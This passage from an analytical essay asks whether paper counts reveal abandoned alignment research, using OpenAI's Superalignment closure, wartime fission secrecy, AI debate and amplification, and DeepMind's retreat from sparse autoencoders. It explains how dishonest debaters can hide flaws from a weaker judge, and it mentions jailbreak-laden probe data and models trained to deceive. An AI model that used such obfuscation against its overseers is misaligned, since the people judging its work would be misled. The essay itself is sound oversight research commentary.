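Sometimes, though, research stops appearing because the company has cut it. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become secondary to products. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI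 had never delivered the promised 20%.

This is much better evidence of a real cut than any publication count, because it comes partly from the person who ran the team and includes which resource was missing. He had just resigned in protest, so he was hardly neutral, but *Fortune*'s sources supported his account.

A count of OpenAI's alignment papers would have been slow to show that its Superalignment team had closed. In July 2024, two months after the closure, OpenAI released a paper on prover-verifier games, a method that trains a model to write solutions a weaker model can check. Leike was a co-author, so the team would still have seemed active that summer.

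OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into other groups. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September 2024, according to a headline under gwern.net's *‘AI safety’ tag*. Leike joined Anthropic to continue working on alignment.

Anthropic has also taken up the question behind the best-known project of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In December 2023, the team published experiments on whether a strong model can learn a task well from a weaker model's imperfect labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A model of about GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4. In April 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on the same problem, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers. Alignment researchers were therefore still working on the question after OpenAI closed the team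 that had made it prominent.

It is fair to say that OpenAI abandoned the Superalignment programme in May 2024, and its alignment research may have shrunk as a result, but it did not stop all alignment work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment problems and published their findings that August.

OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 should have had almost no effect on the number of alignment papers, because the team's job was not alignment research. OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Data Phoenix describes its job as explaining that mission, and the effects of AI, to employees and the public. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its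 leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

In the press, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) nevertheless presented the closure of Mission Alignment as following that of Superalignment. Someone who lists closed safety teams by name could mistake that closure for a second loss of alignment researchers, just as a keyword classifier can accept an irrelevant paper. The closure may still be evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Achiam's new job, studying how the world will change because of AI, overlaps with his old one, but the other six people were no longer working as a team.

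*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under Mia Glaese in 2026, and that Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems group, was to leave at the end of July. An internal memo said that demands on safety were increasing as the company trained and released models faster. The merger could put safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, or it could leave them less time for work unrelated to the next release. Either way, the old team names will disappear from new papers, so anyone who counts safety papers by team name will record a decline.

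Longer-term evidence also points towards real cuts. Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, which argued that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. The magazine had seen memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. Documents written at the time are better evidence than memories, though both men fell out with OpenAI's leadership and one is a direct competitor. The documents also concern the company's general commitments, and are weaker evidence of how many people still work on a given research question.

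### Nuclear fission research after 1940

Physics had a similar case during the Second World War. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence for nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in January 1939. A review by Louis Turner a year later covered about a hundred papers. Then American papers on fission stopped appearing. Gregory Breit, a physicist who feared that Germany would use the results to build a bomb, persuaded journal editors in 1940 to send him fission papers before printing them, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones.

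In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, which should have interested every physicist in the field. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, looked for responses in foreign journals at a university library in Voronezh. He found none, and saw that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The government ordered uranium research to resume that September, but it also had reports from spies in Britain, so it is unclear how much his letter mattered.

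Flyorov was right, but he could not have known it from the absence of papers alone. Papers would also have stopped if the physicists had lost interest, or if they had all gone to work on radar, as many did. He had better grounds in knowing that fission had been one of the most active topics in physics, that nobody had published a result that closed it, and that the prospect of an enormously powerful explosive was an obvious reason for secrecy.

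The speed of the change also pointed to censorship. When scientists lose interest in a topic, a few papers usually still appear, from students finishing their theses or authors who had already submitted their work to a journal. Suppose the chance that no such papers appear is 10% after a loss of interest and 90% under censorship (both figures are invented). A complete stop is then nine times as likely under censorship. The three AI companies all still publish alignment research, and a gradual fall in their output would fit stricter publication rules, a change of outlet or a smaller team about equally well.

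Some of the missing fission-era papers eventually appeared. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the *Physical Review* a report on element 94, later named plutonium, in January 1941, and the journal printed it in 1946. Someone who counts papers by print date will find a gap during the war and a burst afterward, but the dates the journal received them show that the physicists had been working all along.

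## Debate and amplification: work that continued under the name "scalable oversight"

Even researchers who publish all their work can drop out of a count if they start describing it in new terms. Researchers at OpenAI proposed two ways for people to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested having two AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, suggested iterated amplification, which means letting a person work with copies of an AI system and training the next version on the results. Many authors now treat both as examples of scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. A search for the 2018 names misses some of the later research, and adding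 "scalable oversight" to the search brings in much work that has little to do with either proposal.

### How debate works

People can train an AI system by rating its answers, but only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions where people can't tell.

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
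3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning. A model can learn this by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned Go.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this line of argument, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection available.

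The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows how this could work. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows the second figure is wrong, so he asks her to split that range again. After at most seven splits, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only needs to check her additions and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits would be enough.

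Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With one adviser instead of two debaters, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

Their experiment was much simpler, because language models in 2018 could not yet debate competently. Two programs revealed single pixels of an image to a weak classifier, each arguing for a different digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

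### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on tasks too large for one person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person could split the comparison into questions about cost, usefulness and risk, give each to a copy of the AI system, and combine the answers.

1. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the current system answer them, and the person works out a final answer.
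2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, so that the person doesn't have to answer every training question.
3. This second model and the copies answer many more questions together.
4. The system learns to give the same final answers directly, without breaking the question up.

The steps then repeat with the improved system. Suppose the question is where a card ends up after 16 repeats of the same shuffle. One copy works out where the card is after 8 shuffles, and another works out where it goes from there after 8 more. Once the system has learned to answer 16-shuffle questions directly, two copies can handle 32. The method works only if a person can coordinate several copies so that they do at least slightly better than one copy alone.

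Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, including a version of the shuffle problem. It learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question up, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of questions with correct answers. The group acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can break up real problems, because a hand-written algorithm took the person's place.

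### The obfuscated arguments problem

Bob can expose Alice's false total only because he knows which half of the range contains the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often avoid exposure by building an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, because a quick test shows that the number has factors, but saying which one would require progress on finding those factors. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, since the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, who could build such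 arguments for every physics question under study.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the error. An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't reject an argument for those reasons alone.

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might be an important limit on both debate and amplification, and they had no fix. They also thought machine learning experiments or theory would be a better way to study possible solutions than more experiments with people. A drop in human debate experiments after 2020 would therefore not show that researchers had lost interest in supervising capable AI.

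### How "scalable oversight" came to cover both

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues did much to spread the term "scalable oversight" with *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), where they credited the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The term is therefore older than the two 2018 proposals, but their abstracts don't use it, so a search of titles and abstracts for "scalable oversight" would miss both papers.

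Bowman and colleagues listed debate and amplification among several techniques for scalable oversight and described a way to test any of them. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result at the end. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Bowman and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra.

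Their own experiment used a simpler method than debate or amplification. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions or questions about a story they had too little time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The results for each task came from only four people.

"Scalable oversight" covers a wider range of research than "debate" and "amplification" do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, combines statistical guarantees with methods for making AI agents act cautiously. Adding "scalable oversight" to a keyword search would recover some debate papers that the old terms miss, but the count could also grow after every researcher had dropped both debate and amplification.

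### Debates between language models, up to 2024

By 2022, researchers could hold debates in ordinary language, but in early experiments, having people debate questions about a text for one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a 2023 study, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a science fiction story, then argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. One baseline was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

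| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% in an earlier study |

For AI judges, debate closed nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. This is some evidence that lying in a debate is harder than telling the truth, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

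Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is easy to beat because an adviser who is wrong half the time can mislead the judge. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate helped on tasks where only the debaters had read a text. It gave the weaker judges little or no advantage on mathematics, logic and other tasks without hidden information. Kenton and colleagues had hoped for a clearer benefit, and suspected that their judge models had seen far more plain questions than debates in training.

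Neither experiment trained the debaters by self-play, which was central to the original proposal. Khan and colleagues instead generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) came closer to the 2018 design. The models used in all of these studies are now well out of date, so we can infer little from the accuracy figures about how debate would work with current ones.

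### Debate research in 2025 and 2026

Theorists have meanwhile tried to solve the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided it by making debaters write out the whole argument, which loses the main advantage of a short debate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues kept the debate short but gave the two debaters different roles, prover and estimator.

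Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each smaller claim is true, not find her mistake. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities are wrong, and he wins.

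Bob could also defeat some sound arguments this way. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims, all of which must be true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If Bob lowers each figure to 99%, the conclusion's chance drops to 37%, and Alice will struggle to show that such small changes are mistakes. The protocol therefore works only if Alice can find an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If she can't, the judge will reject her claim even if it is true, which is safer than accepting a false one.

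An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised paper is dated July 2026. A publication count would probably miss this later work, because databases such as ETO's file a paper under its earliest year, in this case 2025.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol that handles the same problems with a stronger guarantee. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should pay more attention to how AI systems learn. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines the risk that a debater could mislead people by how it frames true evidence.

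Experiments have continued too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) returns to using debate in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before the debate, so that it doesn't credit debate for answers they already knew. The contrast in its title matters for earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who used AI judges as stand-ins for people.

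Some of the people involved have changed employers. Irving worked on prover-estimator debate at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and has since helped to launch Resolution, a nonprofit whose research plans include scalable oversight. He announced that it had received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Another co-founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, also came from the institute, where he led strategy and operations for its £30 million Alignment Project, according to his MATS profile. If the institute now publishes less on debate, part of the reason may be that Irving continues the work elsewhere. Resolution launched under the name Sequent, so a search by organisation would need both names.

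### Counting by title and by citation

One can follow the two proposals by counting papers with "debate" or "amplification" in the title or abstract, or by counting papers that cite the 2018 originals. A small, hand-picked sample shows how the results can differ. It contains 14 papers that cite the debate proposal: Bowman and colleagues' paper, the three debate experiments from 2024, prover-estimator debate, the five debate papers from 2026, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), *Confirmation bias* (2025), *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

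| Years | Papers citing the debate proposal | With "debate" or "debating" in the title | Also citing the amplification proposal | With "amplification" in the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 2 | at least 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 | at least 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 6 | 5 | at least 2 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 9 | at least 8 | 0 |

The increase over time is not meaningful, because the sample favours recent papers. The relevant comparison is between the columns. A title search for "debate" finds 9 of the 14 papers. Searching abstracts as well would add Kenton and colleagues' paper but still miss Bowman and colleagues', which discusses debate and amplification but names neither in its abstract.

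A title search for "amplification" finds nothing, and would miss even the original paper, whose title uses "amplifying". A search for any form of the word would wrongly match the paper on prover-estimator debate, whose abstract mentions that AI can "amplify human judgement". Searches for "debate" also return papers on using several language models to improve translation or arithmetic, which are unrelated to supervising a stronger system.

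Citations can make a proposal look more active than it is. *The Alignment Waltz* cites Irving and colleagues mainly for contrast, since it trains two models to cooperate on safe answers instead of competing. *Confirmation bias* cites Christiano and colleagues for the general point that a weaker system's feedback could improve a stronger one. Neither citation shows that anyone is developing the cited method. Analysts would have to read how each paper uses the proposal it cites, and they might still disagree, as they do about which papers count as safety research.

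### When authors stop citing the source

Citation counts also miss the influence of ideas that have become too familiar to need a reference. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Biologists who mention that DNA is a double helix rarely cite Watson and Crick's 1953 paper, because every reader already knows the fact.

Suppose 50 papers a year use debate to supervise AI. In the first year, all 50 cite the 2018 proposal. Five years later, only 10 of the 50 do, and the other 40 cite a recent survey or no source for the method. Citations have fallen by 80%, even though just as many papers use the method. If those 40 papers also call it "adversarial review", a keyword search for "debate" will miss them too. An analyst who used both counts might take their agreement as strong evidence of a decline, even though the method's success caused both errors.

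Irving and colleagues' paper has not reached this point, since new papers on debate still cite it regularly. The sample includes only papers that cite it, so it can't show how many leave the citation out. But credit for some related ideas has already moved to a later paper. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* both credit Bowman and colleagues when they introduce scalable oversight, though Bowman and colleagues credited the 2016 paper. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) also appears to credit them with sandwiching, which they took from Cotra. Anyone who traced citations to Cotra's proposal would miss this benchmarking paper.

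Researchers' own accounts can show that work continued when citations don't. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described his research on debate as a fork of older ideas, especially those in Irving and colleagues' paper. Such a statement is better evidence of continuity than a citation, because he was explaining where his research plan came from.

### What is left of each proposal

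Whether the two proposals survive depends on which part of them one means.

| | Debate | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can a person judge answers that are too hard to check alone? | How can a person train AI on tasks too large for one person to judge? |
| Still studied? | Yes | Yes, within scalable oversight |
| Mechanism | Two AI systems learn to argue before a weaker judge | A system learns to imitate a person working with copies of it |
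| Still studied? | Yes, often in changed forms | Little published sign of it |
| Central claim | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | A person can coordinate several copies to outperform one |
| Still studied? | Yes, with stricter conditions | Little direct testing |

Debate is clearly still an active research topic. Researchers have changed the rules and weakened some of the original assumptions, but they are still working on the same game and the same central claim, largely under the same name. Debate has therefore been "absorbed" only in the sense that it now belongs to a larger topic.

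People still disagree about how much debate can contribute to alignment. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, but listed some debate work at Google DeepMind among the exceptions. One commenter objected that debate only produces rewards for training, and that good rewards alone don't make an AI system aligned. This is a reasonable criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped studying it.

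The case that researchers dropped amplification as a training scheme is much stronger. In 2020, many of the plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* used its basic framework. Two years later, Bowman and colleagues grouped it with self-critique and described both as people supervising a model with help from a second model that points out problems. That description leaves out the original scheme, in which copies of a model answer subquestions and a new version learns to imitate the team. None of the 14 papers in the sample is about training a system this way. Christiano, the main author of the proposal, has also moved to a different line of research at the Alignment Research Center. On this view, only the general aim of using AI help to extend human judgement survives.

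Debate keeps some of amplification's original structure, though. Prover-estimator debate also breaks hard claims into easier ones, and Irving and colleagues were already discussing how to combine debate and amplification in 2018. A company could also be using something close to amplification without publishing it. One commenter on *PSA* regretted that people who make commercial models more honest learn a lot about scalable oversight but don't publish what they learn.

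Alignment researchers therefore most likely gave up iterated amplification as a separate training method, at least in published work, but kept working on the problem it was meant to solve. Nobody seems to have announced this change, and the obfuscated arguments problem can't fully explain it, because that problem affected debate just as much. Debate may have lasted better partly because it is easier to test. A researcher can have two existing models argue and measure the judge's accuracy the same day, while amplification needs repeated rounds of training before there is much to measure.

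## Sparse autoencoders: a research team's withdrawal compared with the paper count

Nobody announced the end of iterated amplification as a separate training method, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly explained its withdrawal from sparse autoencoder research in March 2025, after losing confidence in the method. We can therefore check whether a paper count would have shown a real withdrawal.

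### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one by one, partly because the model seems to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a few active features chosen from a much longer list. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise.

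The SAE's encoder gives every feature a strength and sets most of the strengths to zero. Its decoder stores a fixed pattern of activations for each feature, multiplies each pattern by the feature's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

(distance between original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × number of active features

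A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer features but also makes its copy less accurate. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs with between about 16,000 and 1 million features, with a target of roughly 10 to 150 active at once.

Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, and an SAE has three features: "question" with the pattern (1, 0), "medicine" with (1, 1) and "French" with (0, 1). The activations (3, 1) equal both 2 × question + 1 × medicine and 3 × question + 1 × French. Both sums are exact and use two features, so the formula doesn't determine whether the text was about medicine or in French. Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts, so researchers need other ways to judge whether an SAE has found them.

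In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science.

### The test on harmful requests

A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They reasoned that SAEs should already help with some practical task if they were a big step forward. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, even when those requests look unlike the ones in the training data.

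The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight the activations, much as Kirchner and colleagues' program weighted its 768 numbers. The team compared it with probes that used only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

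The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests. They turned other harmful requests into harmless prompts by asking, for example, how many words the request contained. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

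| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit the training examples | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The scores are AUCs, as was the 0.75 for Kirchner and colleagues' classifier of alignment papers. The linear probe's score means that it ranked almost every harmful prompt above almost every harmless one. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

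The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAEs, the score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs seem to have discarded information that a probe needs for new kinds of prompt.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and other formatting differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover such patterns about as well. Their study, which shares two authors with the DeepMind post, also found that SAE probes did not consistently beat strong alternatives. *Takeaways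 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the group's earlier ones.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to make a model forget information or to steer its behaviour. The successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. SAEs also had known faults, such as absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For instance, a "European city" feature might not activate for Paris because a "Paris" feature does.

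The team therefore gave fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment" and planned to explore other directions, including comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It also suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. But the team wrote in the post, "we are not committing to giving up on SAEs", recommended further work on their limitations and said it could imagine returning. By the definitions in the first section, the team's research on improving SAEs is dormant rather than abandoned.

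Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to trace computations inside language models, objected that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs because even a perfect one might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues partly conceded this, since they had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. A team member replied to Marks that the decision rested on several failed applications and many known faults. Marks's objection is a good one, but it is a stronger criticism of the experiment than of the decision.

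### How many papers appeared before and after

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and closely related areas. The team searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing papers, for work on sparse autoencoders, dictionary learning, mechanistic interpretability, language models, feature circuits and activation steering. They found 194 different candidates and selected 138. The next table gives their classification by main topic, with yearly totals added.

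| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 12 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Feature methodology | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
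| Total (arithmetic) | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The total almost tripled in 2025, the year of DeepMind's decision, and by October the 2026 total had passed the figure for all of 2025. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures are not a growth curve. They selected the studies for a critical survey and concentrated on 2024 to 2026. Like Riedel and Deibel, they also count a 2024 preprint towards 2025 if it was formally published that year. For example, their reference list dates a paper by Gao and colleagues to 2025, while McDougall and colleagues date it to 2024. Some of the apparent growth in 2025 therefore comes from work finished before the DeepMind post. The yearly totals also don't separate January and February 2025 from the months after the decision.

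But other evidence also suggests that SAE papers kept increasing. In September 2025, McDougall and colleagues, all of whom had signed the March post, wrote of "a surge of recent work using SAEs". The wider field was growing too. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that includes SAEs, at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. The number of SAE papers very probably did keep rising, but the survey can't show how fast.

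The kind of research may also have changed as the total rose. Dictionary design, which covers new kinds of SAE, is the category closest to the work DeepMind's team set aside. It accounted for 28% of the studies in 2024 (5 studies), 23% in 2025 (12) and 15% in 2026 (10). With so few studies, the decline could easily be chance or an effect of the selection, but it shows how one line of research could shrink while the total grows.

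### Why researchers kept publishing on SAEs

Some papers were probably under way when the team decided to withdraw. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June, three months after the post, and was co-written by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a lead author of the post. Anyone tracking the DeepMind team by its members' papers that summer would have seen no sign of a withdrawal.

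Ready-made SAEs also let people start working on the topic without training their own, which is expensive. At least 64 of the 138 studies in the survey used or compared existing SAEs rather than mainly building new ones. Many of the newer studies apply SAEs to different kinds of data. Studies of speech or multimodal data (text combined with images or sound) rose from one in 2025 to 11 in 2026, accounting for 10 of the 13 additional studies.

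Other researchers knew about DeepMind's conclusions and continued working on SAEs. *SplInterp* (2025), on understanding and training SAEs, cites the March post and appeared two months after it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (September 2025) examines how SAEs behave as they gain features. *SoftSAE* (2026) introduced a version that adjusts the number of active features to the complexity of each input. Anthropic developed cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate how activations change across several layers. McDougall and colleagues credit these transcoders with opening new ways to study jailbreaks and cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer.

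The people who continued had different hopes for SAEs. Marks wanted to remove an unwanted influence from a model when nobody has labelled data that isolates it, and he never expected a complete list of the model's concepts. In his example, a classifier predicts people's jobs from their biographies, and researchers use SAE features to stop it from relying on gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the result less impressive. The DeepMind team still saw promise in using SAEs to explore unexpected behaviour and generate hypotheses. A 2025 position paper by Peng and colleagues, which the survey cites, recommends them for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones.

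Later results partly support DeepMind's pessimism about the second use. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers tried to control which language a model answers in. A simple method that edits the activations directly scored 84.5, while an SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

Papers that criticise SAEs also increase the count. Kantamneni and colleagues' mostly negative study appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether SAEs do better than random baselines. Many such papers could appear before a general retreat from SAEs, making the topic look more active. A count of arXiv papers would also miss the March post, because the team judged the results a poor fit for a paper and published them on a forum.

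### Whether DeepMind's team returned

The team was soon training SAEs again on a very large scale. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025) released SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues' technical paper is dated 16 September, six months after the decision.

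This was a return to SAEs as tools, mainly for other researchers. In its March post, the team had said that SAEs would stay in its toolkit. The project also included some new research, such as a better way to start training SAEs that cover several layers. But the team's priorities had not gone back to those of 2024. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems with a measurable bearing on safety. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

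The team added five posts to its forum series, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, in June 2026, and none of their titles mentions SAEs. The posts cover topics such as how models behave when they recognise a test and where Gemini's safety properties come from. The researchers may still have used SAEs in some of this work, but improving the method no longer seems to be one of their main goals.

### How long a withdrawal takes to appear in the count

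A decision like DeepMind's may not show up in a paper count for more than a year, because papers take time to write and then face the publication delay discussed for infra-Bayesianism. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team posts one SAE preprint a month, each after nine months of work, and that a conference publishes each one eight months later. The team starts no new SAE papers after March 2025, while other groups' output grows by half each year.

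| SAE papers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's preprints | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The team's conference papers | 12 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Other groups' preprints | 88 | 132 | 198 | 297 |
| All preprints | 100 | 144 | 198 | 297 |

The preprint count stays level throughout the year the team withdraws, and the team's conference papers don't disappear completely until 2027. The total for all groups never falls. Its growth slows from 44% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, but few readers would take that as a sign that a group had left.

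Work on all 144 SAE preprints from 2025 had begun by the end of March that year. The 2025 total would therefore have been the same whether no team, one team or every team had stopped starting SAE papers after March, so its likelihood ratio for community-wide abandonment is 1.

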